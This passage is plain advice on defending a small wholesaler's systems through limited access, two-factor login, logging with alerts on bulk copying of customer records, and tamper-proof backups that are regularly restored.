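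Limiting access makes a break-in less useful to the attacker, as with the wholesaler's maintenance account. Requiring a second proof of identity at login means that a weak or stolen password is no longer enough to get in. These limits take some discipline to maintain, because people ask for extra access when they are in a hurry and rarely ask to have it removed.

Anthropic recommends comprehensive logs, which let a company notice that an account is behaving strangely and later work out what the intruder touched. The wholesaler would benefit most from an alert when any account copies a large number of customer records, whatever flaw let the intruder in. A person or an agent has to be ready to act on the alert at any hour, and a small company may have to pay an outside service for that.

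The wholesaler also needs to be able to recover from attacks that get past its other defenses. It needs copies of its order and payment data that an intruder on the network can't change or delete, and it needs to practice restoring them. These copies also help when a rushed patch breaks the ordering system. They can't undo data theft, so the wholesaler should also delete customer data it no longer needs.
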